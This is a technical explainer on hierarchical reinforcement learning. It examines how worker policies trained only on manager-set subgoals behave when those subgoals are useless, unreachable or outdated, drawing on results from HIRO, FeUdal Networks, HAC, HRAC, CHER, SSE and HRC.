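A worker that never sees the task reward can't learn that a subgoal is useless, however long it trains. The manager receives the task reward collected while the subgoal was active, so it can learn this, but it can respond only by setting a different subgoal.

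### Two routes to the same subgoal

A blind worker can also reach a sensible goal by a harmful route. Suppose an ant moves one unit at a time along a grid from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It can go through (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both routes take two steps. A bomb at (1, 0) subtracts one point from the manager's reward. HIRO's goal reward is minus the remaining distance, so each route earns −1 on the first step and 0 on the second. The worker's Q-values for the two routes are therefore equal. The penalty appears only in the manager's total for the goal period, which is −1 for the route through the bomb and 0 for the other.

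If the worker takes each route half the time, the manager learns that this subgoal loses half a point on average. The manager can't tell the worker to avoid the bomb, because the subgoal specifies a destination and not a route. It can send the ant to (0, 1) and then to (1, 1), but that uses an extra goal period. The two routes are equally good for the worker only because they are equally long. If the safe route were longer, the worker's best policy would be to go through the bomb, whether the penalty was 1 point or 1,000.

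*Hierarchies of Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation* (2021) calls this kind of solution recursively optimal. The lower level pursues each subgoal as well as possible, but the whole agent can still fall short of the best solution, even with the best possible upper level. In return, the paper's robots learn from short stretches of experience, which uses data more efficiently and helps them cope with new layouts.

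The argument applies only when the bomb changes the reward and leaves the effects of actions unchanged. If the bomb threw the ant backwards, the route through it would take longer and the worker would learn to avoid it. If the bomb ended the episode, the result would depend on the goal reward. A worker that earns positive rewards for progress would lose its future rewards. HIRO's formula never gives a reward above zero, so a worker far from its subgoal might even do better by ending the episode, if its training counts the end as worth zero.

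### Holding one goal fixed

The closest thing to a direct test is the Seaquest experiment in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. It held one goal fixed for a whole episode, whereas the manager would normally revise its goals as the game went on. Maps of the submarine's positions showed that it stayed in one part of the sea. The worker kept following the goal whether or not it was useful at the time. A goal that sends the submarine up for air, for example, is pointless when the oxygen tank is full.

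A similar test used a water maze, a virtual version of a classic animal experiment in which the agent has to find a hidden platform in a round pool. The DeepMind team drew goals at random, with no connection to the platform's location, and held each one for 200 steps. Different goals again produced different patterns of movement. When the manager set the goals, the agent behaved much more purposefully. It searched various places until it found the platform, and on later trials it searched along a circle at the right distance from the centre.

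These experiments show that the worker's behaviour depends on the goal even when the goal serves no purpose. They don't show how a worker trained only on its manager's goals behaves, because these workers had also learned from the task reward. They may have learned some behaviours, such as surfacing for air, partly from the game's score and partly from the goal reward. The network's design also makes the goal influence every action. The evidence consists of maps and paths, with no figures for how many points the worker lost by following a fixed goal.

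### Where useless goals come from

Useless goals come most often from an untrained manager, but a trained one can also issue them to explore. At every step, the manager in FeUdal Networks has a small probability of sending a random goal instead of its own choice. Because the worker sums the last ten goals, a random goal affects its instructions for ten steps.

Goals can also be useless because they don't mean anything. In *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023) trained simulated robots with three levels of control. In a two-legged walker, for example, workers control individual joints, sub-managers coordinate the legs, and one manager directs the whole body. The goals are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, and the system has to learn what to put in them. A scoring rule measures how well each level follows its goals. Marzi and colleagues warn that a badly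 designed rule can produce degenerate solutions, in which a level gets a good score without doing anything useful.

The paper doesn't work through an example, but its formulas suggest one. A sub-manager's goal reward measures how closely a summary of its part of the body, such as a leg, matches the goal it received. Training the sub-manager to give better commands also changes how the system computes this summary. A sub-manager could therefore raise its reward by changing the summary instead of how the leg moves. If the summary always pointed in the same direction as the goal, the sub-manager would receive the maximum reward even if the robot was lying on the floor. FeUdal Networks avoids a similar problem in its manager's training by treating the description of the state as fixed. Even without this problem, learned goals can work badly, as they did in the HIRO benchmark.

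Marzi and colleagues partly accounted for meaningless early commands. In the walking tasks, they added 1 to the cosine score, so goal reward runs from 0 to 2 and no level gets a negative reward for not following its commands. Because an episode ends early if the robot crashes, a worker also collects more reward by keeping the robot upright, even when its commands are meaningless. They also added the task reward at every level, because levels with only goal reward can settle into poor behaviour.

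To see whether the goals had acquired any meaning, the researchers recorded the commands sent to matching left and right joints of a trained walker over one episode. The commands rose and fell with the robot's gait, and the curves for the two sides crossed when it took a step. In that robot, at least, the goals were clearly connected to the movement.

Marzi, Alippi and Cini later dropped the scoring rule in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method, HiMPo, rewards the worker with the advantage of the level above, which is how much better the outcome under a goal was than that level had predicted. HiMPo divides this amount equally among the actions taken under the goal. If the advantage is 10 and the goal lasts five steps, each action gets a reward of 2.

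The invariance argument doesn't apply to HiMPo's worker. The worker never receives the task reward directly, but its own reward is an advantage that depends on the task reward. If a useless goal leads to a worse result than predicted, the worker gets a negative reward even if it followed the goal perfectly, which is what reward hiding was meant to prevent. In exchange, Marzi, Alippi and Cini prove that a worker that maximises this reward also serves the task. The proof assumes that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, that goals don't last too long and that the other levels stay fixed while the worker learns.

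### What pointless practice is good for

A worker still gets practice from pursuing goals that serve no purpose. Dayan and Hinton's system could reuse its knowledge of the maze after the goal moved, and Jameson's low level learned to control the pole from random plans. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deliberately includes this kind of practice as a stage of training. The lower level learns to navigate a grid while an upper level picks destinations at random. The lower level gets 1 point for reaching the current destination and −1 for every other move. These trips serve no task, but they teach the lower level to reach whatever place a later manager might choose.

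A designer can also use one worker for many tasks, because a blind worker's problem stays the same when only the task reward changes. *MGHRL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) did this with a simulated robot arm. The worker learned to move the gripper to any position its manager specified, and its reward was 0 for reaching the position and −1 otherwise. Only the manager learned to adapt to new tasks, using its experience of earlier ones. For each type of task, Fu and colleagues trained the system on 50 variants, with different starting positions and targets, and tested it on 10 more.

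The system succeeded in 76% of tests at pushing a box, 36% at sliding a puck and 92% at picking up and placing a box. HAC, which used one policy for all the variants and wasn't specifically trained to adapt to new ones, managed 41%, 23% and 13%. The difference suggests that much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right subgoals, not in reaching them. But PEARL, which has no levels, did slightly better at pick-and-place, with 98%. It had a more informative task reward, but the result shows that splitting the agent into levels isn't always necessary.

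Pointless subgoals can also take the agent to places it would not otherwise have visited. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested several explanations for the success of hierarchical methods on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks. They found that most of the benefit came from better exploration, which makes a pointless subgoal less wasteful than it looks. However, simpler exploration methods, inspired by hierarchy but without its levels, performed about as well, which weakens the case for having a hierarchy.

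The worker spends time learning skills the agent never needs, which Dayan and Hinton had already called very inefficient for some tasks. The wasted time grows with the number of possible subgoals. A worker in a small maze has time to learn every route, but a worker in a game with dozens of tools and materials may spend most of its training on skills unrelated to the final goal.

### Choosing subgoals that matter

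Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, try to avoid this waste by working out which subgoals contribute to the final one. Their method, HRC, is for tasks where the agent must collect or make things in the right order. In their small example, a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe. Obtaining each item is a subgoal, but the task reward comes only with the pickaxe. The worker's reward is 1 if it achieves its current subgoal and 0 otherwise, so it is still blind to the task reward, however the system chooses subgoals.

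HRC represents the task as a graph. An arrow from wood to pickaxe means that wood contributes directly to making a pickaxe. Some items need everything that points to them, as the pickaxe does, and others need only one of several alternatives. HRC finds the arrows by experiment:

1. The worker learns to obtain the items that need nothing else, such as wood and stone.
2. HRC chooses one item the worker can already obtain and adds it to a set for experiments.
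3. The agent obtains items from this set in random order, taking random actions after each one. HRC uses the results to estimate the graph.
4. If the graph shows that new items are now within reach, the worker learns to obtain them.
5. HRC returns to step 2, and stops once the final item has joined the set or there is nothing left to add.

If the set contained only stone, HRC would probably miss the pickaxe, because the agent also needs wood to make one. Once wood is added, the agent can have both, and HRC can detect the connection.

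In step 2, a simple version of HRC chooses the next item at random. The targeted version estimates each item's causal effect on the final goal, which is the chance of achieving the goal if the agent has the item, minus the chance if it doesn't. It calculates both chances by running its learned model of the task forward for 20 steps, once with the item and once without it. If the model is accurate, an item that plays no part in reaching the final goal has an effect of zero. Khorasani and colleagues also propose a rule that looks for the lowest-weight path through the graph, which suits tasks where any one of several items will do.

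Even in the targeted version, the worker practises some useless skills. In step 4, it learns to obtain every item that has come within reach, whether or not the item helps with the final goal. If wood can be made into either a useful handle or a useless ornament, the worker learns to make both. The targeting does avoid further experiments to find out what the ornament might lead to. The graph also limits the orders that higher levels can give. When the agent is trying to make a pickaxe, they can ask only for the items that point to it in the graph, so they can't order the worker to make an ornament.

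Khorasani and colleagues show that, in theory, the targeted strategy can greatly reduce the expected number of steps the agent takes in the environment during training. If the subgoals form a tree, with n subgoals and b branches at each point, this number grows no faster than b(log n)² under the targeted strategy and at least as fast as bn² under the random one. For a family of random graphs, the targeted bound is n^(4/3 + 2c/3) log n, where c lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when there are more arrows, while the number of steps under the random strategy grows at least as fast as n². The exponent in the targeted bound is 1.5 when c is 0.25, but it approaches 2 as c approaches 1, and the bound then no longer guarantees any advantage. These results assume that HRC finds the arrows without error and that it takes equally long to get from any subgoal to the next.

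In practice, targeting made much less difference. Khorasani and colleagues measured how long several methods took to reach a 50% success rate on 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the game in which the agent collects materials and makes tools.

| Method | How it handles subgoals | Minutes to 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| HRC, targeted | Expands the graph from the item with the largest causal effect | 33.7 |
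| HRC, random | Expands the graph from a random item | 38.1 |
| OHRL | Two-level learner, with useless subgoals removed by hand | 133.8 |
| HAC | Learns several levels together, without a causal graph | 185.5 |
| HER | Two-level learner, without that removal | 249.1 |
| CDHRL | Earlier causal method that explores its selected subgoals at random | 352.3 |

Targeting saved 4.4 minutes, or about 12%. The random version of HRC was still far ahead of the other methods, so targeting can't account for most of the advantage. The rest probably comes from learning skills in the order the graph suggests and from the limits on what higher levels can tell lower ones to do.

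Judging by their descriptions, OHRL and HER are both two-level Q-learning systems that use relabelling to learn from failed attempts, and they differ mainly in that Khorasani and colleagues removed the useless subgoals from OHRL by hand. Removing them cut the training time of an ordinary two-level learner by 46%, but this was not enough to match HRC. The times are averages without any measure of spread, and they include each method's computation as well as its time playing the game.

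HRC can treat a useless item as important if its graph has a false arrow, or overlook an item the agent needs if an arrow is missing. In 2D-Minecraft, its graphs had on average 6.3 false arrows and 6.0 missing ones, compared with 15.6 and 4.2 for the discovery method used in CDHRL. When Khorasani and colleagues hid 20% of the variables from the system, the targeted version slowed down only slightly, and less than the random one.

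HRC also needs a list of the possible items in advance, and its theory assumes that an item, once obtained, stays available. These conditions suit crafting games better than HIRO's ant tasks, where any position on the floor could be a subgoal. Khorasani and colleagues suggest converting continuous observations into discrete categories first, but leave this as an extension.

Other methods use causality differently. In *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a subgoal is an increase or decrease in some variable, and the policy for that subgoal can use only basic actions and those subgoals that the learned causal model links to the variable. The top level can choose any subgoal the agent has learned or is still learning, including one that doesn't help with the task. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects states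 where the agent's behaviour strongly influences what happens next. A junction in a maze might qualify because it opens up many routes, even if none of them leads to the exit.

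## What happens when the goal cannot be reached?

A useful subgoal is wasted if the worker can't reach it before the goal period ends. The formula for the goal reward determines how a worker trained only on that reward behaves in this case, and with some formulas it learns to stand still.

### A worker at a wall

Suppose a worker moves one unit per step on a grid and has a goal period of five steps. It starts at (0, 0), and its subgoal is (2, 0). A long wall runs between the two points, and its only gap is three units north. The shortest route goes up to (0, 3), across to (2, 3) and down to (2, 0), which takes eight steps, so no policy can reach the subgoal in time.

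HIRO's goal reward, minus the remaining distance, gives the following results for standing still and for starting on the detour:

| Step | Reward for standing still | Position on the detour | Reward on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | (0, 1) | −2.2 |
| 2 | −2 | (0, 2) | −2.8 |
| 3 | −2 | (0, 3) | −3.6 |
| 4 | −2 | (1, 3) | −3.2 |
| 5 | −2 | (2, 3) | −3.0 |
| Total | −10 | | −14.8 |

Standing still earns more reward, even though the detour takes the worker most of the way to the subgoal. If only these five steps count, the best policy is to stay at the wall.

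HIRO's worker is a little less short-sighted than this, because its Q-values are computed as if the subgoal were permanent. The worker loses 17.8 points over the complete detour and nothing more once it arrives. If it stands still, it loses 2 points per step for as long as it stays there, which adds up to 18 points by the ninth step. A worker with a discount factor close to 1 can therefore learn to go round the wall. But it first has to find the gap by trial and error, and its reward gets worse with each of the three steps towards the gap.

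*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) explains that straight-line distance misrepresents the worker's progress because there is rarely a straight path to the subgoal. Its method, G4RL, uses a graph of the states the agent has visited to learn a distance that reflects how states connect. If this distance exactly matched the number of steps along the shortest open route, the first five steps of the detour would earn −7 − 6 − 5 − 4 − 3 = −25, while standing still for the same five steps would earn −40, so the worker would head for the gap.

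The cosine reward in FeUdal Networks would also favour the detour if the state consisted only of map coordinates and standing still scored zero. With the goal fixed at due east, the worker would earn nothing for the three steps north and about 1.3 for the two steps east, although it would not have arrived.

HAC gives a reward of −1 per action until the worker succeeds. If the subgoal is out of reach, every series of five actions earns −5, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Levy and colleagues also restrict Q-values to the range from −H to 0, where H is the goal period. With H = 5, a subgoal eight steps away therefore gets no higher a Q-value than one the worker can never reach. The worker's behaviour then depends on what its network has generalised from practice on other subgoals, and Levy and colleagues warn that the agent may "act erratically".

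### A bad subgoal or a weak worker?

When a subgoal leads to little task reward, the manager can't tell whether the subgoal was a poor choice or a good one that the worker failed to reach. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this ambiguity makes training harder, especially early on, when the worker can't yet reach any of its subgoals. The manager might stop setting a subgoal just before the worker learns to reach it, or keep setting one that the worker can never reach.

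Dayan and Hinton's rule is not to update a manager when its worker disobeys. This only partly solves the problem, because a manager that learns only from orders its worker has carried out can never learn that an order is impossible.

Later researchers have tried testing subgoals, restricting them, adding the worker's return to the manager's objective, and ending the episode after a failure. All four methods change what the manager learns, but the worker still receives none of the task reward and so cannot take it into account.

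### Testing subgoals

HAC trains the manager as if the worker were already perfect. In an example from Levy and colleagues, a robot has to reach a yellow flag, and the worker gets up to five actions to reach each subgoal (H = 5). The manager sets a subgoal, but after five actions the robot is somewhere else. HAC then replaces the subgoal in the manager's recorded experience with the place the robot actually reached, as if the manager had chosen that place and the worker had gone straight there. The manager's reward is 0 if the robot reached the flag and −1 otherwise.

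Levy and colleagues call the replacement a hindsight action. It keeps the worker's failures out of the manager's records, so the manager can learn which series of places leads to the flag while the worker is still learning to move between them. FeUdal Networks does something similar when it credits its manager with the direction the agent actually took. HAC also uses hindsight goals, which treat a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. These goals ensure that each level has some successes to learn from, even when it has missed every goal it was given.

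However, a hindsight action is always a place that the worker reached within H actions. If the manager sends the worker to (2, 0) and the worker stays at the wall, the manager's record will show a request for (0, 0). No matter how often this happens, the records will contain nothing about (2, 0), so its Q-value will be whatever the manager's network extrapolates from other subgoals. If that value is too high, the manager will keep choosing (2, 0), and no hindsight record will correct it.

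Levy and colleagues therefore added subgoal testing. HAC tests 30% of subgoals by making the worker follow its current policy exactly, without the random variation it normally uses to explore. If the worker misses the subgoal after H actions, the manager receives a penalty of −H for proposing it. HAC sets the discount factor to 0 in this record, so the penalty doesn't depend on where the worker ended up. The effect on a subgoal's Q-value depends on how difficult the subgoal is:

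- If even a perfect worker would need more than H actions, the manager's only records of the subgoal are penalties, and its Q-value falls to −H. This is what happens to (2, 0).
- If the current worker can reach the subgoal, testing has little or no effect.
- If a perfect worker could reach the subgoal but the current one can't, the Q-value settles at an average of the penalty and the values learned from hindsight. HAC creates a hindsight record after every subgoal but tests only some of them, so the hindsight values usually dominate. For example, if nine records point to a value of −2 and one to −5, the average is −2.3.

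The manager can therefore rule out impossible subgoals while keeping those the worker may soon master. It also slightly favors routes the worker can already follow.

Levy and colleagues compared this scheme with two alternatives in an ablation with three-level agents. The first had no testing, and its upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in H actions. These subgoals had high Q-values, as expected given the missing records. The second penalised every missed subgoal, even when the worker missed it while exploring at random, and it also performed significantly worse. Levy and colleagues think the penalties made the upper levels set subgoals that were too close, because random exploration is more likely to make a worker miss a distant subgoal than a nearby one. An upper level that sets only nearby subgoals needs more of them to complete the task, and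 a longer sequence takes longer to learn.

HAC outperformed HIRO on all three tasks in their comparison, which involved swinging up a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and moving an ant to a target. But Kreidieh and colleagues could not get their modified version of HAC to solve a task in which a two-legged robot dribbles a football. Zhang and colleagues found that a hierarchy whose worker learned from hindsight goals did worse than their own method, HRAC, on every task. They suggest that hindsight goals may give the worker too much extra to learn.

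### Keeping subgoals within reach

HRAC discourages the manager from choosing distant subgoals. It measures the distance between two states as the fewest steps, on average, that any policy would need to get from one to the other. In the wall example, (2, 0) is only two units from the worker but eight steps away. HRAC limits the manager to places within k steps, where k is the goal period. With k = 5, this rules out (2, 0) but allows (2, 3), which is five steps away.

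Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this limit does not reduce what the manager can achieve. If the manager set (2, 0) as the subgoal, an optimal worker would start along the eight-step route and be at (2, 3) when the goal period ended. The subgoal (2, 3) would have produced the same five actions. Their first theorem states that any subgoal at least k steps away has a replacement within k steps that makes an optimal worker take the same k actions. The replacement is the state the worker would have reached after k steps on a shortest path to the original subgoal. The proof uses the fact that the first part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. If there were a quicker way to (2, 3), there would also be a quicker way to (2, 0).

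The second theorem extends this to a sequence of subgoals. If an optimal manager would set distant subgoals, there is a sequence of nearby ones with the same Q-values, so restricting the manager to nearby subgoals doesn't rule out the best solution.

A nearby subgoal can also help a worker that is far from optimal. HRAC uses the same distance-based goal reward as HIRO, which favoured staying at the wall when the subgoal was (2, 0). With (2, 3) as the subgoal, the worker receives a total reward of about −8.1 over five steps for taking the detour through the gap, compared with about −18.0 for standing still.

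Both theorems assume that the environment is deterministic, so an action always has the same result in the same state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. In a noisy environment, the number of steps to a subgoal varies between attempts, and a nearby replacement may not produce quite the same behaviour as the original. Zhang, Guo and colleagues prove in a follow-up, *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that the limit can reduce the value of the best solution in such environments, but only by a bounded amount that depends on how the environment behaves.

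HRAC can't calculate these distances exactly, so it estimates them from experience. It keeps a table of which places the agent has travelled between within k steps, using trips from different stages of training, and trains a network to generalise from the table. In the ant tasks, it first divides the floor into squares of one unit by one unit. The manager then loses points in proportion to

max( d/k − 1, 0 )

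where d is the estimated number of steps to the subgoal. If the estimates are accurate, this is 0 for (2, 3) and 8/5 − 1 = 0.6 for (2, 0). The limit is therefore a penalty, which a large enough task reward can outweigh.

Zhang and colleagues tested HRAC on two grid-world tasks and three ant tasks, with five runs each. It performed about as well as HIRO in a grid maze with frequent rewards and better on the other four. A version given a perfect table of distances did no better than the version that learned them, so estimation errors apparently weren't limiting HRAC's performance. To test the deterministic assumption, they added random noise to the ant's position at every step. HRAC's final performance in Ant Gather and Ant Maze was similar at all three noise levels, and it still outperformed HIRO at the highest.

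Another version gave the manager a fixed penalty for setting a subgoal outside the allowed region, an approach that Zhang and colleagues attribute to HAC. It did worse than HRAC. Their explanation is that HRAC's penalty changes smoothly with distance, so the manager can learn from it which way to move a subgoal, while a fixed penalty indicates only that the subgoal was wrong. This does not quite test HAC, because HAC penalises subgoals that the current worker misses, while HRAC's limit depends on what the best possible worker could reach. A subgoal can therefore satisfy HRAC's limit and still be too hard for a worker in the middle of training.

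A more recent method, from *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates how far the worker can get and moves the subgoal closer until it is within that range. It builds on an older technique that splits the trip to the target at a midpoint, chosen to make the longer of the two legs as short as possible. In the wall example, (1, 3) is a midpoint because it is four steps from both the worker and (2, 0). If a midpoint is still too far away, the method repeats the search with that midpoint as the new target.

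### Adding the worker's return to the manager's objective

Kreidieh and colleagues make the manager partly responsible for whether its worker succeeds. In their method, CHER, the manager maximises

(manager's return) + λ × (worker's return)

The manager's return is the discounted sum of task rewards, the worker's return is the discounted sum of goal rewards over a goal period, and λ sets how much the worker's return counts in the manager's objective. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary feudal hierarchy. With a higher λ, a subgoal the worker can't approach lowers the manager's objective even if the task reward is the same. This helps the manager distinguish a useless subgoal from one that is out of reach.

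CHER connects the manager's output directly to the worker's input while the manager is learning, rather than adding the worker's return to the manager's reward. This makes it possible to calculate how the worker's return would change if the manager moved the subgoal slightly, and to adjust the manager accordingly. This information is used only to train the manager, so the worker still learns from goal reward alone.

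Kreidieh and colleagues ran each method ten times. On Ant Gather, CHER scored 4.10 ± 0.18 points and the same hierarchy with λ = 0 scored 3.04 ± 0.54. CHER learned more slowly at first, but it scored about a third higher and varied less between runs. On a traffic task, in which automated cars have to smooth out stop-and-go waves on a one-lane motorway, CHER scored 4,546 ± 431 and the λ = 0 hierarchy scored 3,852 ± 200. In Ant Maze, the two did about equally well when the ant only had to walk straight ahead, but CHER learned several hundred thousand steps sooner when the target was further round the corridor.

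These results required small values of λ, between 0.005 and 0.02. In Ant Gather, very low values improved the worker's return but did not noticeably change performance on the task. Moderate values slowed early progress but later led to better results. Large values slowed learning further or stopped it completely.

The formula suggests one way a large λ could do harm. A manager rewarded mainly for its worker's return could do well by telling the worker to stay put, even if this neglected the task. Staying put is the easiest goal to reach, and it earns a worker with HIRO's goal reward the maximum of 0. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the worker's return at high λ was not much better than at the λ that worked best for the task. Kreidieh and colleagues say only that the signal from the worker becomes too strong.

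*Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) presents BrHPO, a method that calculates how reachable a subgoal turned out to be at the end of each goal period and uses the result to train both the worker and the manager. CHER, by contrast, uses a missed subgoal as an additional signal for the manager only.

### Ending the episode after a failure

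Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) take a harsher approach in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, ending the episode as soon as the worker fails to reach a subgoal. The manager gets no reward for that subgoal or for anything it might have done afterwards. They argue that hindsight, which counts every place the agent passes through as an intended subgoal, helps the worker but harms the manager. With hindsight, the manager has no reason to stop choosing subgoals that fail, so it wastes many decisions on them.

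In their method, SSE, the manager can choose any point on the map, and there is no short, fixed goal period. A planner finds a route to the point through a grid of waypoints. The worker heads for each waypoint in turn, receiving a reward of 0 when it gets there and −1 for every other step. In the wall example, the manager could choose (2, 0) directly and leave the planner to find the gap. At first the planner might send the worker straight into the wall. If the worker makes no progress for 500 steps, SSE treats the attempt as a failure and ends the episode.

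SSE stores up to two records after a failure. One shows the manager's chosen subgoal with a reward of 0 and no future value. The other shows the last waypoint the worker reached, as if the manager had chosen it, with any task reward the worker collected on the way. Together they mark the boundary between what the worker can and can't do. If the worker reaches the subgoal, the manager gets the task reward the worker collected and the episode continues.

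Ending the episode after a failed subgoal punishes the manager only if the task reward is never negative. In the main experiments of Hwang and colleagues, the agent earned 1 or 5 points for reaching keys and goals and 0 otherwise, so an early end could only lower the manager's score. If the same rule were used in HIRO's Ant Maze, where the task reward is negative, the manager might do best by setting a subgoal the worker would fail to reach, because the episode would then end with a score of 0.

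The rule also makes the manager cautious, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. Because it loses everything after a failure, the manager learns to avoid any region where the worker has failed, including regions it will have to cross later. SSE compensates with a separate exploration policy that ignores past failures and chooses with equal probability between the final goal, the subgoal the manager currently rates highest and a rarely visited place. This policy chooses every subgoal at the start of training, and its share then falls to between 10% and 20%.

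The planner also learns from failures. It multiplies the cost of going to a waypoint by five times the local failure rate, if that factor is more than 1. For example, if 40% of visits to an area end in failure, the cost of entering it doubles. This steers the planner toward longer routes through safer areas, but it can still use the risky route if there is no alternative.

Hwang and colleagues tested SSE on nine tasks with distant goals and rare rewards, and found that it outperformed earlier methods overall, though the size of its advantage depended on the task. In a U-shaped maze with a narrow passage, SSE needed 432 episodes to reach a 60% success rate, about as many as the 425 needed by BEAG, an earlier method that plans on a grid but has no manager. NGTE, which has both a manager and a graph, needed 726. In a larger maze where the ant has to collect a key before going to the goal, SSE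 reached 60% after 1,658 episodes, while BEAG and NGTE never did. SSE also took less time to compute each episode (18 seconds, compared with 57 for BEAG and 119 for NGTE), partly because its failed attempts end early.

The hardest maze had two keys, which the ant had to collect in order. After about 3 million steps of training, SSE solved it with three subgoals, one for each key and one for the final goal. When Hwang and colleagues replaced its special records with ordinary ones, or trained the manager with hindsight instead, the system did not learn the task at all. This supports their argument against training managers with hindsight, but in describing the hindsight version they don't mention subgoal testing, which Levy and colleagues had added to stop managers from choosing impossible subgoals.

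SSE also relies heavily on its planner, which assumes a known map area that it can divide into a grid. In Ant Push, the moving block made the graph unstable, and Hwang and colleagues had to freeze the planner's costs partway through training. For problems with too many dimensions to divide into cells, they developed a version that replaces the grid's counts of visits and failures with neural networks. It solved all nine tasks but learned more slowly.

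### How often do workers reach their subgoals?

A task score doesn't measure how well the worker reaches the manager's subgoals, because an agent can succeed at the task after missing many of them or fail after reaching them all. Some recent papers measure this directly.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2025) compared the subgoals that several managers set in a W-shaped ant maze with the places the ant reached. HIRO's subgoals were often unachievable and failed to guide the ant to the target. HRAC set nearby subgoals, but they often got stuck in dead ends, where every nearby option looked worse than staying. This is a practical limit on HRAC's theorems, which guarantee that a good sequence of nearby subgoals exists but not that the manager will find it.

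HIDI, the paper's own method, had the smallest gap between the subgoal and the place reached. This is partly because HIDI trains the manager to imitate relabelled subgoals that match what the worker can currently do. A small gap could also mean that the subgoals were too easy, since a manager that always told the ant to stay put would have no gap. But HIDI also learned faster and succeeded more often than the other methods across the benchmark, so overly easy subgoals can't explain its small gap.

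In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that reaching subgoals differs from completing the task. Their system, DSP, learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Its manager generates subgoals that resemble the places reached k steps later in the recordings, and a guidance setting controls how strongly it favours places that lead towards the final goal. The researchers measured reachability as the percentage of generated subgoals that were valid states and that the worker got close enough to in k steps or fewer.

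Raising the guidance from 1 to its normal setting, which is 3 for ant mazes, made the worker reach somewhat fewer of its subgoals but improved task success. In a separate comparison on the largest ant maze, the same change raised the success rate from 43.8% to 69.2%. Success probably improved because getting partway to an ambitious subgoal can be more useful than reaching an easy one exactly. At a guidance of 10, however, the manager proposed more invalid and unreachable places, and task success fell.

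Designers therefore have to decide how much failure to accept. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* sets a minimum success rate for each subgoal during training. Harder subgoals build on easier ones, so a minimum that is too low leaves them relying on skills that often fail. If the minimum is too high, the agent may run out of time perfecting one skill and never get to the next. The researchers tested several values on a task that involves obtaining silver ore and settled on 50%.

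## What happens when the goal goes out of date?

A subgoal that is useful and within reach when the manager sets it can later go out of date. The world may change while the worker is on its way. The task may change, so that a subgoal the manager has learned to favour no longer earns any task reward. Or the worker may learn to respond differently to the same subgoal, so that the manager's stored experience no longer matches the worker's behaviour. A worker that doesn't see the task reward can't correct for any of these changes, so most of the remedies change the manager.

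### When the world changes on the way

Suppose the manager sets a new subgoal every c steps, as in HIRO. If the world changes just after the worker's first step, the worker pursues the outdated subgoal for another c − 1 steps, or nine if c = 10, before the manager can replace it. Some recent methods still work this way. In Srivastava and Jerath's method, for example, the manager makes decisions only at steps 0, c, 2c and so on.

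FeUdal Networks has a milder version of the same delay because its worker acts on the sum of the last ten goals. If the manager reverses its goal and keeps to the new direction, the old goals outweigh the new ones for four steps and cancel them on the fifth. The sum points in the new direction from the sixth step on.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) worked out when an agent should abandon what it is doing. They studied options, which are sub-policies that each come with a rule for when to stop. Ordinarily, an agent that has chosen an option follows it until it stops. Under their interruption rule, the agent compares two values at every step. Q(s, o) is the task reward it can expect if it continues with option o from state s, and V(s) is the task reward it can expect if it chooses afresh. It drops the current option if

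Q(s, o) < V(s)

Suppose the agent is walking towards an apple worth 1 point when the apple disappears. Continuing is now worth 0. If there is another apple nearby and choosing a new goal is worth 0.8, the agent turns round at once.

Sutton and colleagues prove that this rule never lowers the expected task reward from any state, and raises it wherever there is a chance of an interruption. If the agent switches once, when a fresh choice has a higher value, and then behaves as before, its expected reward goes up. The same argument applies to every later switch. The proof assumes that the values are correct for the world the agent is in, so the state must include the fact that the apple is gone.

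Interruption can help even if nothing in the world changes. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent goes all the way to each landmark. With interruption, it cuts corners by turning towards the next landmark as soon as that looks better, and the trip takes 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

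The rule needs values measured in task reward, which a blind worker doesn't have. In the apple example, a worker with HIRO's goal reward and three steps to go expects a total of −2 − 1 − 0 = −3, whether or not the apple is still there. Applying the rule to these values would make matters worse, because the subgoal of staying put has a value of 0, the maximum, and the worker would drop every subgoal that required it to move.

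The manager does have task values, but to use them this way it would have to check the subgoal at every step. It would also have to account for the time left in the goal period, since heading for a place ten steps away is worth less when only two steps remain.

### Subgoals with deadlines

If the world changes predictably, the manager can plan for the change, but it needs to know when the worker will reach each subgoal. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, give the example of a robot arm that has to return a tennis ball. If the worker's reward favours reaching each subgoal as fast as possible, the worker speeds up as it learns. Subgoals that once brought the racket to the ball on time will then put it in place too early. HAC's hindsight actions don't fix this, because they correct the place in the manager's record but not the time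 the worker took to get there.

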